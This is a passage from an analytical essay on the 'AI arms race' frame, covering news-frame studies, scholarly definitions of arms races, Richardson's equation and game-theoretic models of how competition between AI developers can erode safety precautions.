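CSET also sorted the uses by purpose, as motivation, explanation or critique. Speakers used the frame as motivation when they wanted to change something, as Eric Schmidt did in citing China's plan when he asked for research money. Explanation described how the world is, and critique questioned the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose, though the shares of motivation and critique grew. Both were more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion as well as news, than in Reuters. Because an article attacking the idea of an AI race counts as a use of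 the frame, the totals measure how often readers came across it, not how many writers believed it.

In the United States, the people who most often used the race frame to motivate action came from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Elsewhere, they came mainly from the French and Russian governments, which fits Emmanuel Macron's AI strategy and Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. China's government was not among the most frequent users, but this may reflect whom English-language reporters quote more than how Chinese officials talk.

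The companies that appeared most often alongside the frame were American, Japanese, Finnish, Indian and Chinese. Finland is probably on the list because of Nokia, which makes mobile network equipment. Ghosh and Loustaunau list, as one example of a correct use of the frame, a sentence about China outpacing other countries in 5G that does not mention AI.

### The peak in 2015

The number of articles using the frame grew over the period, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory in Seoul, China's New Generation Plan and Putin's remark. CSET took the later decline in share as a sign that reporting on AI had become more sophisticated and diverse.

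That may be right, but 293 articles over eight years average only 37 a year, so the share in any one year is rough. In July 2015, AI researchers also warned of an arms race in an open letter on autonomous weapons, and a news report that quoted them would have counted as a use of the frame. Such warnings probably make up some of that year's peak.

Some of the passages that the annotators marked may not concern rivalry over AI. One describes a robot climbing out of a car in record time while other robots "in the competition" got stuck. It appears to come from a report on a Pentagon robotics contest whose final took place in June 2015.

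### A search of 7.9 million articles

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise for CSET on a much larger scale in *Contending Frames*. They used the LexisNexis database to search 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked in those articles for the competition frame and three others, listed in the table below, and found at least one of the four in 3,207 of them, or 2.6 percent.

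| Frame | Articles, 2012–2020 | Articles, 2020 only | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

(The first column adds up to more than 3,207 because some articles used two frames.)

The competition frame was clearly the most common of the four, and in 2020 it appeared about as often as the other three combined. But some outlets used another frame more often. *The New York Times* used the killer robots frame in 121 articles and the competition frame in 105. The investors' website Seeking Alpha used the "world without work" frame more than three times as often as the competition frame.

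The ranking also depends on which frames Imbrie and colleagues chose to count. They noticed several others that they did not count, including surveillance, biased systems and AI's tendency to fail in unfamiliar situations. Any of these might have been more common than competition.

### What the search caught and missed

Imbrie and colleagues had 125,567 articles, too many to read, so they classified them with a rule. An article counted as using the competition frame if "AI" or "artificial intelligence" appeared within 20 characters of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "battle", "competition", "conflict", "rivalry", "superiority" or "strategic advantage". This rule covers "AI arms race" but misses "the rivalry between the United States and China over AI", because more than 20 characters separate "rivalry" from "AI". It would also miss Putin's sentence about the ruler of the world, which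 contains neither "AI" nor any of these terms.

The researchers tested for such misses by reading 250 of the AI articles in which the search had found no frame. They found "only six" that did use one of the four frames. That is 2.4 percent, which across the roughly 122,000 unmarked articles would be about 2,900, nearly as many as the search had found. The sample is small, so the true number could easily be 1,100 or 6,000. Either way, the search seems to have missed a large share of the articles that used a frame.

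The annotators also found the competition frame in only a small minority of articles. They read a sample of 10,000 from LexisNexis and found it in 649 of the 9,984 that mentioned AI, or 6.5 percent. That is nearly five times the 1.4 percent from the automatic search, partly because the annotators interpreted the frame broadly. They counted a television host's remark that Amazon was "so far ahead of everybody else" in machine learning, and a web developer's boast that it was "growing its leadership in Artificial Intelligence". The search figure is probably too low for race talk of all kinds, while the annotators' figure includes a good deal that few people would call an AI race.

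The automatic search also produced false hits. It would match an article about a start-up that won "an AI competition" or a software company offering customers a "strategic advantage with AI". Such phrases are common in press releases. Three press-release distributors, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied about 43 percent of the articles that mentioned AI and 30 percent (509 of 1,702) of those that used the competition frame.

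Press releases add to the number of articles that use the competition frame, but they lower its share of AI coverage. Without those three services, the frame appeared in about 1.7 percent of AI articles instead of 1.4 percent. In *Forbes* and *The New York Times*, it appeared in around 3 percent. These figures are approximate because they are calculated from each outlet's rounded share of the total, but they suggest that journalists used the frame two or three times as often as publicists did.

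Much of this competition was between companies. In articles using the frame, AI companies accounted for 36 percent of all mentions of organisations, US government bodies for 17 percent and foreign governments for 1.4 percent. Google was the most frequently mentioned organisation, and Donald Trump the most frequently mentioned person. Imbrie and colleagues did not separate rivalry between states from rivalry between firms, though they suggested doing so. Their 1,702 articles are therefore often poor evidence about the US–China race in particular, since an article using the frame might be about Amazon and Microsoft competing for cloud customers.

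### More articles, but not a larger share

The 2021 figures also allow a rough estimate for the years before 2020. If 728 articles were 1.3 percent of the AI articles of 2020, there were about 56,000 AI articles that year, or nearly half of the nine-year total. That leaves 974 uses of the competition frame from 2012 to 2019, in about 70,000 articles, which is 1.4 percent. So the frame appeared almost as often in 2020 alone as in the previous eight years together, while its share of AI coverage hardly changed. (Some of the jump is due to LexisNexis, which included outlets in 2020 that it had not covered before.)

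The number of articles about an AI race rose after 2015, but more slowly than the number of articles about AI overall. Newspapers and companies were writing about AI far more often, usually to report earnings or announce a product. Imbrie and colleagues found that the race frame's share of AI articles fell after 2015 and then levelled off through 2020. A regular reader between 2017 and 2019 could still fairly have concluded that the idea was spreading, because they would have seen more and more articles about it.

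The competition frame could have become more common in articles that discuss what AI means for society even as its share of all AI articles fell. A rough check is to compare it with the other three frames. Competition made up 47 percent of all uses of the four frames before 2020 and 50 percent in 2020, so its share barely changed.

Imbrie and colleagues nevertheless thought that general news outlets had "converged" on the competition frame. They suggested that foreign policy specialists adopted harder language between 2012 and 2015 and that the wider press perhaps picked it up from them. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, and nobody traced the language from one outlet to another. Imbrie and colleagues described the earlier study as covering specialist outlets, but 85 percent of its hits came from Reuters, which supplies general newspapers worldwide. The two specialist publications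 contributed 44 articles in eight years.

### Washington and Hong Kong

LexisNexis did not include *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *MIT Technology Review* or The Verge. This is a serious gap for a study of race language, because the *Journal* and the *Post* had both published prominent articles about an AI race.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022) partly fill this gap in *A 'New Arms Race'?*. They compared how the *Post* and the *South China Morning Post*, an English-language Hong Kong newspaper, portrayed AI, China and the United States in 3,055 texts. They read some of the articles and analysed the whole set with software that recognises names, such as those of countries and companies, and with lists of words associated with each frame.

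The *Washington Post* and the *South China Morning Post* both presented AI as a versatile technology with great potential, but they differed over risks and conflict. The *Washington Post* was more critical of AI, while the *South China Morning Post* presented it as a source of economic growth and global influence. Readers of either paper could learn that the United States and China were competing, but they could form different ideas of what was at stake.

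Nguyen and Hekman attributed the contrast to culture, but ownership may also have contributed. The Chinese internet company Alibaba, which was investing heavily in AI, had bought the *South China Morning Post* in 2016. The newspaper is also unrepresentative of the mainland press, which works under much stricter censorship and publishes mostly in Chinese.

### Newspapers, Congress and Twitter, 2017–2019

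In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, the political scientist Daniel Schiff (2024) counted frames in *New York Times* articles and in Twitter messages from members of Congress and the public. His counts cover the three years in which race language became common in Washington. His competition frame was about rivalry between countries, especially the danger of losing to China. He compared it with an innovation frame, about economic growth, and an ethics frame, about harms such as bias and inequality. The percentages below are calculated from his totals.

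| Source, 2017–2019 | Items about AI | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* articles | 5,773 | 90% | 68% | 69% |
| Tweets by members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| Tweets by the public | 4,895,518 | 19% | 5% | 4% |

The 69 percent figure for the *Times* is far higher than the 3 percent implied by the LexisNexis search. The two counts cover different years and selections of articles, but that can't explain a gap of more than twenty to one. Schiff probably used a much looser test. A long article has room for language about growth, ethics and foreign rivals, and most *Times* articles about AI met the test for all three frames. The 69 percent alone doesn't show that the race frame dominated the newspaper, because the figure for the innovation frame was 90 percent.

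Comparisons within each row are safer, since Schiff applied the same method to all three frames. Innovation was the most common frame in every row. Competition was as common as ethics in the *Times* and the least common frame for both groups on Twitter. Even members of Congress, who created the NSCAI in this period, tweeted about AI ethics more than twice as often as about competition. Their tweets may understate their interest in rivalry, because politicians use Twitter to address voters and do much of their defence work in committees. Still, if competition with China had been the main way Congress talked about AI in public, it should have appeared in more than 187 tweets in three years.

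Schiff also came closest to measuring influence, by testing whether public attention to AI, or to one of the frames, predicted what members of Congress later tweeted about. Attention to AI in general and to its economic benefits did, but attention to competition or ethics did not. He warned that his method can show that one group's messages tend to follow another's, but is weak evidence of causation.

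Tweets are also weak evidence of what shaped policy decisions. The race frame could have influenced policy without being common in the press or popular with the public, if the people who used it had an audience among policymakers. CSET found that senators, Pentagon officials and technology executives, who had such an audience, used the frame to motivate action. Congress adopted many of the NSCAI's recommendations.

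## Whether "arms race" is the right term

CSET's researchers counted "arms race" together with milder words such as "rivalry" and "competition", which suited a study of news coverage. Scholars of international relations use the term more strictly. In 2018 and 2019, several of them argued that the competition over AI was not an arms race, while others thought one had begun or soon would.

### What counts as an arms race

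The American political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race in 1958 as a peacetime build-up of weapons by two states or alliances, driven by conflicting aims or by fear of each other. Colin Gray, a British strategist, gave a more detailed definition in 1971. Between them they set these conditions:

- two or more states regard each other as adversaries;
- each plans its armed forces with the other's in mind;
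- they compete in the number or the quality of their weapons;
- the numbers or the quality rise quickly;
- they are not yet at war.

Britain and Germany met all five criteria before the First World War. In 1909, British ministers feared that German shipyards were building battleships faster than the German government admitted. They debated whether to order four or six new battleships, and eventually ordered eight.

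Scholars disagree on how quickly military spending must grow to count as an arms race, and some set no threshold. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, used a stricter test that Michael Wallace published in 1979. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation, to be normal, and said that in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. He also required that the rivals be roughly equal in strength and that the pressure to spend come from their military rivalry, not domestic politics.

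### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and Quaker, had driven an ambulance in the First World War and wanted to know why arms races sometimes run out of control. He described each country's build-up with an equation. If *x* is one country's level of arms and *y* is its rival's, then *x* changes over time at the rate

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

The term *ky* is the country's reaction to its rival's arms, and it grows as the rival arms. The term *ax* is the burden of the country's own arms, which slows further arming. The constant *g* stands for grievances or ambitions that would make the country arm even against an unarmed rival. The rival follows the same equation with *x* and *y* exchanged.

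Suppose both countries have *a* = 1, *g* = 1 and *k* = 0.5. When each has 2 units of arms, the reaction adds 1, the burden subtracts 2 and the grievance adds 1, so nothing changes. They build up when both have less than 2 and cut back when both have more. If they did not react to each other, they would settle at 1, so the rivalry doubles their arms, but the buildup stops at 2.

With *k* = 1.5 there is no such resting point. At 2 units each, the reaction adds 3, and both countries' levels rise at a rate of 2 units a year. At 10 units each, they rise at a rate of 6 units a year. The table shows what happens if both start from zero.

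| Years | Arms of each country, k = 0.5 | Arms of each country, k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 1.7 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 38.2 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 295 |

In this symmetric case, escalation depends on whether *k* is larger than *a*, that is, whether each country reacts to its rival more strongly than its own costs restrain it. The model allows arms to grow without limit, whereas real countries run out of money, come to terms or go to war well before that. But it is still a useful check on a common inference, because evidence that the United States and China were responding to each other in AI would not show that their responses would escalate.

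Nobody could have estimated *k* for military AI in 2019, because that required several years of spending figures from both countries and China published none for military AI. Even *x* is hard to define because, as Scharre noted, nobody can count AI systems the way they count ships or missiles.

### The security dilemma

Many arms races begin with a security dilemma, in which one state's precautions make another less safe. Horowitz expected such a dilemma over AI. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when offensive and defensive weapons look alike. With much military AI, the two are hard to tell apart. Software that recognises vehicles in drone footage can help to detect an attack or plan one, and a rival cannot tell from outside which its owner intends.

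Scharre cited the political scientist Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less safe can be sensible because it may deter the rival from attacking. But if the rival responds, both may spend more for the same balance of power or end up with a worse kind of war. For example, Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared French work on gas. Gas made soldiers on both sides suffer more, and neither side gained much from it.

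Scharre thought "security dilemma" described military AI better than "arms race" did, and a security dilemma can exist while budgets are small. His main worry was speed. In 2016 Robert Work, then at the Pentagon, asked what the United States should do if its competitors used "Terminators" that made decisions, "even if they're bad", faster than people assisted by machines. A military that kept people in charge might feel forced to automate too, and its rivals would then automate further. Eventually a battle could move too fast for political leaders to stop.

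Scharre compared this to financial markets, where programs that trade in milliseconds have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. States have no regulator above them, so they would have to agree on circuit breakers themselves.

His article opens with the sentence "There is no AI arms race," but he conceded that competition over speed resembles an arms race in the looser sense biologists use, in which predators and prey keep evolving to outrun each other and neither gains. In 2021 he was describing something that might happen, as militaries then let machines act at their own speed mainly to defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming rockets and missiles.

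### American and Chinese military AI, 2017–2019

The United States and China regarded each other as rivals by January 2018, when the Pentagon named China a strategic competitor. The Third Offset and the Chinese military's response to it suggest that each country was also planning at least partly with the other in mind. Project Maven fits this pattern less well, since its first task was to help in the war against the Islamic State.

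Elsa Kania surveyed military AI programmes in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (Defense One, April 2018). Project Maven had begun to deploy its algorithms, and the Pentagon was planning a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to bring its AI projects together. The Chinese military was working on swarms and on software to help submarine commanders make decisions. Russia wanted smarter missiles and better electronic warfare. Some of these were weapons, but Kania expected much of AI's early military use to be in jobs such as analysing video, managing supplies and predicting when equipment would break down.

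It is much harder to say whether military AI was growing at the pace of an arms race. Scharre cited a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon's AI-related research and development came to $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion. He concluded that military AI spending was "nowhere near large enough" to be called an arms race.

This does not quite apply Wallace's test, which concerns how fast spending grows, not how large it is. A new kind of weapon always starts as a small part of the budget. If AI spending had doubled every year in both countries, many people would reasonably have called that an arms race, even at 0.7 percent.

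Total military spending, which Wallace measured, supports Scharre. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that American and Chinese military spending each grew by about 5 percent a year after inflation in 2018 and 2019, which Wallace would have considered roughly normal. But an AI race would hardly change the total. For AI alone to raise the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 percent, American spending on it would have had to jump from $5 billion to $40 billion in a single year.

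In 1958, Huntington distinguished races in the number of weapons from races in their quality. He noted that in a race for quality, a government can pay for new weapons by giving up old ones. An AI arms race would mostly be about quality, so a flat budget would not rule it out. Researchers would have to look at how quickly better systems reached the armed forces, and they had little information on this, particularly for China.

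The available evidence suggests that no full arms race had started. *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?* (Diehl and Lambach 2022), a German essay on great-power rivalry in AI, cites a study which found that in 2017 the United States was the only large arms exporter to treat improving autonomous weapons as a central strategic aim. In April 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official who wanted more money for AI, said, "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it." Taken literally, his statement means that only one side was competing. The two countries were perhaps in the early stages of an arms race in a few kinds of weapon under Gray's looser definition, but were not in one under Wallace's.

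### Is AI a weapon?

The most common objection to "AI arms race" was to the word "arms". Kania wrote that AI is a catch-all name for many techniques, not a weapon or a single technology. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, made this objection central to her 2019 article "The Frame Problem" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In Diehl and Lambach's summary, she argued that AI always depends on other systems, so it can at most be a component of a weapon. The philosopher Peter Asaro found it "a bit silly" to imagine great powers in an arms race over statistical methods, and suggested "math race" instead.

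The argument that AI is not a weapon is convincing for AI as a whole. If a Chinese hospital gets better at reading X-rays, nobody in the United States is in more danger. The argument is less convincing for military AI, because arms races have always involved components. Britain and Germany competed over the engines of their battleships as well as the guns and armour, though an engine is not itself a weapon. Roff accepted that autonomous weapons meet the definition of a weapon. Diehl and Lambach therefore recommended distinguishing three things: the general competition over AI, a possible contest in autonomous weapons, and a distant contest over superintelligence, which might upset the nuclear balance and set off a real arms race.

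Tim Hwang, formerly Google's policy lead for AI, and Alexander Pascal of the Carnegie Endowment objected more to the word "race". *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* (Pascal and Hwang 2019) responded to Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, who had said in a televised debate that the United States was "potentially losing the AI arms race to China right now". Pascal and Hwang asked what the two countries were racing towards. They argued that machine learning is used for tasks as different as recognising objects in photographs and composing symphonies, so it is unclear what it would mean for a country to be "better" at all of it. They expected AI to improve drones and battlefield awareness only gradually in the foreseeable future. They also thought the talk of a race reflected American insecurity, like the earlier fears of Soviet technology and of Japan's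 economy in the 1980s.

Their question is worth putting to a politician who promises to win. It matters less for the scholarly term, because arms races in the strict sense have no point at which one side wins either. Britain stayed ahead in battleships, at growing cost, until the First World War, but never reached a number at which it had won.

The critics were still concerned about China. Pascal and Hwang supported spending to stay ahead in military and intelligence uses of AI. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019), which introduced the *Bulletin* issue containing Roff's article, quoted another contributor, the cyberspace scholar Chris Demchak. She agreed that AI had not started a new arms race, but thought people should worry instead about a larger problem, the "profound disruption to the existing global order" if China came to dominate digital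 technology.

### Writers who kept the term

The signatories of a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons hoped to prevent an AI arms race. Edward Geist, a historian of nuclear weapons, replied in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race* (Geist, 2016) that it was pointless to debate whether to start one, because AI research and defence had been connected for so long that the race was "already well under way". He also thought the signatories had defined the problem too narrowly, because some of the riskiest military uses of AI do not choose or attack targets. For example, software that helped one country find another's hidden missile launchers could make a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

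The long connection between AI and defence shows that armed forces wanted the technology, but not that two of them were building it up in response to each other, which defines a race. Geist's second point is stronger, and it weakens the idea that an AI arms race could only be about autonomous weapons.

Michael Horowitz also kept the term, but in *The Algorithms of August* (Foreign Policy, 2018) he predicted many AI arms races rather than a single contest between the United States and China. Countries and some armed groups would develop or adapt algorithms for particular tasks. North American companies had invested between $15 billion and $23 billion in AI in 2016, more than ten times what the American government spent on unclassified AI programmes. Because private companies did so much of the work, countries such as Canada, France and Singapore could make progress too.

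This is easier to test than the claim of a single race. A researcher could ask whether two particular navies are building underwater drones in response to each other, and might find a race in drones but not in supply software. *The Geopolitics of AI-Driven Arms Races* (2025), a collection of essays in the journal *Geopolitics*, similarly replaced the single race with overlapping competitions in areas such as nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare. But Horowitz's use of the plural also stretches the term considerably. If every country that adapts an algorithm for its army is in an arms race, then ordinary modernisation counts as one too, and Wallace had devised his threshold to distinguish the two.

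Graham Allison used the term in its most familiar form when he warned of "an unconstrained AI arms race between the two digital superpowers". The warning appeared in *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, the *National Interest* version of the paper in which he called for America to win. In February 2020 the commentator Crispin Rovere replied in the same magazine, declaring in his title that the AI race "is an Arms Race". Rovere accepted the label but complained that Allison had not justified it. He argued that Allison's military examples, such as better displays for pilots, were improvements to existing equipment, and that Allison had not explained why the future should depend on being ahead in them.

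Rovere identified a gap in most claims of an AI arms race, including many more alarming than Allison's. To fill it, someone would have to name a military capability that AI makes possible, show that a rival without it would be in serious danger, and show that both countries were hurrying to get it. A lead in face recognition or mobile payments would not qualify, but the ability to find hidden missiles might, as might the competition in speed that Scharre feared.

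### Innovation races and rivalry between companies

Economists have long studied innovation races, and their usual example is a patent race. For instance, two drug companies work on the same treatment, and the first to finish gets the exclusive right to sell it. The loser may have wasted its money, but patients benefit from the invention whoever wins. An arms race brings no such benefit to people outside the two competing countries, and people inside them pay for weapons they hope never to use.

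Competition between AI companies is mostly of this commercial kind. *AI and Arms Races*, from the think tank CEPA, points out that profit drives the leading companies and that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of their success. A country's success is harder to measure because there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that an "artful selection" can support almost any story.

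But governments wanted national rank and military strength from AI as well as commercial success, so four researchers in Germany, Stefka Schmid, Daniel Lambach, Carlo Diehl and Christian Reuter, proposed the term "geopolitical innovation race" in a 2025 article, "Arms Race or Innovation Race?". They compared 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union with what one would expect in an arms race. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter also summarised the article in German in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("the dangerous image of the AI arms race", 2025).

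In a pure arms race, each side's gain is the other's loss. Schmid and colleagues found that the three governments they studied wavered on this. The governments treated experts, patents and research results as assets in a national struggle, but also praised international standards and cooperation from which everyone could gain. States in an arms race also act as single units, while these governments described themselves as guiding networks of companies, universities and agencies. They wanted growth and status as well as security. A Chinese paper mentioned "killer bees", and American papers discussed military uses, but all three governments seldom presented AI as a weapon and more often presented it as a key technology for the whole economy.

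The German researchers mainly set out to study how governments wanted people to see the competition, and strategy papers are good evidence of that. The papers are weaker evidence that no arms race was going on, because governments write them partly for show. An army building autonomous weapons as fast as it could would be unlikely to say so in a public document about innovation.

Schmid and colleagues argue that the race metaphor itself helps tie innovation to national rivalry, yet their new term keeps the word "race". They might answer that the rivalry is real and that a name without it would also mislead people. According to their research group's summary, PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), they found a middle ground in which governments have chances to cooperate across borders but rarely use them. The argument over the name continued in June 2026, when Harding (2026), who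 directs a programme on AI and geopolitics at Cambridge, published a collection of essays questioning the arms race metaphor.

### What follows from choosing the wrong term

People who mistake a broad technological competition for an arms race tend to judge it by relative strength, and so see every Chinese advance as an American loss. Pascal and Hwang thought this would make the United States less willing to share data and software, including for work on disasters, pandemics and climate change, where the two countries have largely the same goals. Roff feared that military language would lead to policies that "escalate rivalry between states" and make actual conflict more likely. A later section examines the evidence for Roff's claim.

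The term can also mislead people who want restraint by pointing them to arms control, the traditional remedy for an arms race, in which states agree to limit certain weapons and check that the others comply. Kania doubted that this would work for AI because companies do most of the research and much of it is public, so a treaty could not easily stop it from spreading. The Islamic State was already using cheap commercial drones. By April 2018, 26 states had called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but she did not expect any major military power to restrict itself, and thought that even states that agreed to a ban would struggle to verify compliance.

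She preferred smaller measures that rivals might accept out of self-interest, such as common standards for testing and fail-safes on military systems. Her precedent was the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States developed it during the Cold War and later shared the technology openly, because any accidental or unauthorised launch would have been a disaster for everyone.

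Geist thought there was an AI arms race and Kania did not, but they gave fairly similar advice. Geist wanted AI researchers to monitor new weapons and help prepare for informal talks between countries, which might later lead to formal agreements. Scharre also supported such talks, along with more testing and more openness about how armed forces test. The choice of term therefore seems to matter less to specialists who have thought about the risks than to politicians and voters, who may hear "arms race" and conclude that their country should build more and do so faster.

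The choice of term matters a good deal when the competitors are companies rather than countries. If Google and Microsoft release products too early because each fears the other, the US government can require both to test first, much as financial regulators imposed circuit breakers on stock markets, and no foreign country has to agree. Calling the companies' rivalry part of an arms race with China makes a domestic problem look like one that only a treaty or a larger defence budget could solve.

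Treating all of AI as an innovation race could be a mistake too, because a government might then leave autonomous weapons, or the use of AI in nuclear command, to the agencies that promote industry. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still rejected "arms race", putting AI at roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget. He called the contest an "adoption competition", which depends on whose armed forces can learn to use the technology. That is probably right about most military AI, and it fits Horowitz's examples of armies that had the same equipment and used it differently. But even with little spending, a contest to adopt a technology first can be dangerous if the technology is a weapon that fires without human approval.

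## Why competition could weaken safety precautions

Testing takes time, so a developer may do less of it if it fears that a rival will overtake it. If its rivals do the same, they can all end up with more dangerous systems than any of them wanted. This can happen even if nobody calls the contest a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this mathematically at Oxford in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which a journal published in 2016. They called their subject an AI arms race, but the teams in their model could be companies as well as countries.

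### A race between two teams

Armstrong and colleagues modelled several teams competing to build the first AI, which they assumed would be extremely powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, which is how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's level of safety.

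A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who builds the AI if *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability mostly determines which team wins, so a team gains little by skipping precautions.

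Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither knows how capable it or its rival is. Both start with a safety level of 0.8, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster, an average loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams have reason to keep cutting safety until it reaches 0.5, where the gain has shrunk to 0.005 and equals the loss. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent.

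With *n* teams, cutting safety by a small amount *ε* brings a gain of *εse/µ* and a cost of *ε/n*. These are equal when

s = µ/(en)

as long as *µ* is less than *en*. Otherwise the teams take full precautions.

Both teams would prefer to avoid this outcome. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model with a formula for each team's expected gain. In the example, this is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both teams took full precautions, because each team wins half the time in either case. But a team that took full precautions while its rival kept its precautions at 0.5 would win only one race in eight.

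### More teams, more hostility, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. In the first case, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they will probably lose if they are careful.

When every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it must keep the second team from overtaking it. Suppose it is 0.3 ahead and *e* is 1. If it took full precautions, the second team could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7, and would do so because it prefers a 70 percent chance of success to certain defeat. The leader therefore cuts its safety to 0.3, so that the second team could catch up only by taking no precautions. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, again up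 to a maximum of 1, so the danger is greatest when the race is close.

The table shows the risk of disaster in several cases, calculated from the paper's equations.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Importance of skill (*µ*) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
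| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety precautions. Hostility between teams always increases it, because it makes losing worse. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims to reduce the risk.

Their most surprising result was that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities, since a team that can't tell whether it is ahead or behind doesn't know when taking a risk would be worthwhile. They wrote in the abstract that danger increases as teams learn more, but acknowledged later in the paper that this is too simple. In the third row of the table, the risk falls from 56 to 42 percent when teams learn about their rivals as well as themselves.

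More teams usually means more risk, but adding teams can sometimes lower it. If each team knows only its own capability, *e* is 0.5 and *µ* is 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams but about 1 percent with five. In this case, only weak teams take risks with safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

The results depend heavily on enmity. In the first row, the risk is 50 percent when teams know nothing, but it would be zero if *e* were 0.5 or less. Few company directors would say a competitor's success was as bad as a catastrophe, but governments might come closer to this view. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which cites the 2013 model, suggests that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

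The model also leaves out time. Richardson's arms race equation describes how rivals react to each other from year to year, but Armstrong and colleagues calculated only where the teams end up. Each team chooses its safety level once, and the team with the highest score always wins. Later researchers changed these assumptions and got different results.

### When luck matters

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, gave the weaker side a chance of winning. If two states have scores of *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

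exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

where *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. As *m* increases without limit, the results approach those of the 2013 model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that decisive races are usually more dangerous, because the reward for cutting corners is more certain. They agreed that states are safest when they don't know even their own capability. But publishing everyone's capabilities generally made a race safer than letting each state know only its own, except when small leads were decisive. In their main illustration, the result reversed at an *m* of about 6. States that learn they are far apart take more precautions, while states that learn they are close cut safety sharply. The second effect is larger only when a small lead is likely to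 win the race.

Nobody knows what *m* is for AI. In the commercial market it looks fairly low, since several companies have held the lead in turn without driving the others out. It would be much higher if the first company to build self-improving AI could keep its lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues took examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about Soviet factories. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had about 40 missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have slowed that race. Sputnik, by contrast, led the Americans to speed up by showing them that a close rival was slightly ahead. These cases are better evidence about speed than about safety, because a country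 can build missiles faster without making each one more likely to go off by accident.

In an extension of the model, the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. States then take even less care, because precautions slow a state down just as much but have less effect on the risk. The extension seems more realistic for AI, since a company can cause an accident without being in the lead.

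### When rivals can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed: International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race in which states can choose to wait. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful technology it has, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or keep learning. In the model, a disaster is worse for both sides than losing the race.

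In one model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. A state that is somewhat behind and strongly averse to losing may gamble on technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance more safely. But if it is so far behind that a gamble would probably fail, or if it doesn't much mind losing, the race is safer when the gap stays open. The most dangerous rival is one that is behind but still has a real chance of winning. In the 2013 model, by contrast, when everyone's capabilities are known, the risk is highest if the top two teams are level.

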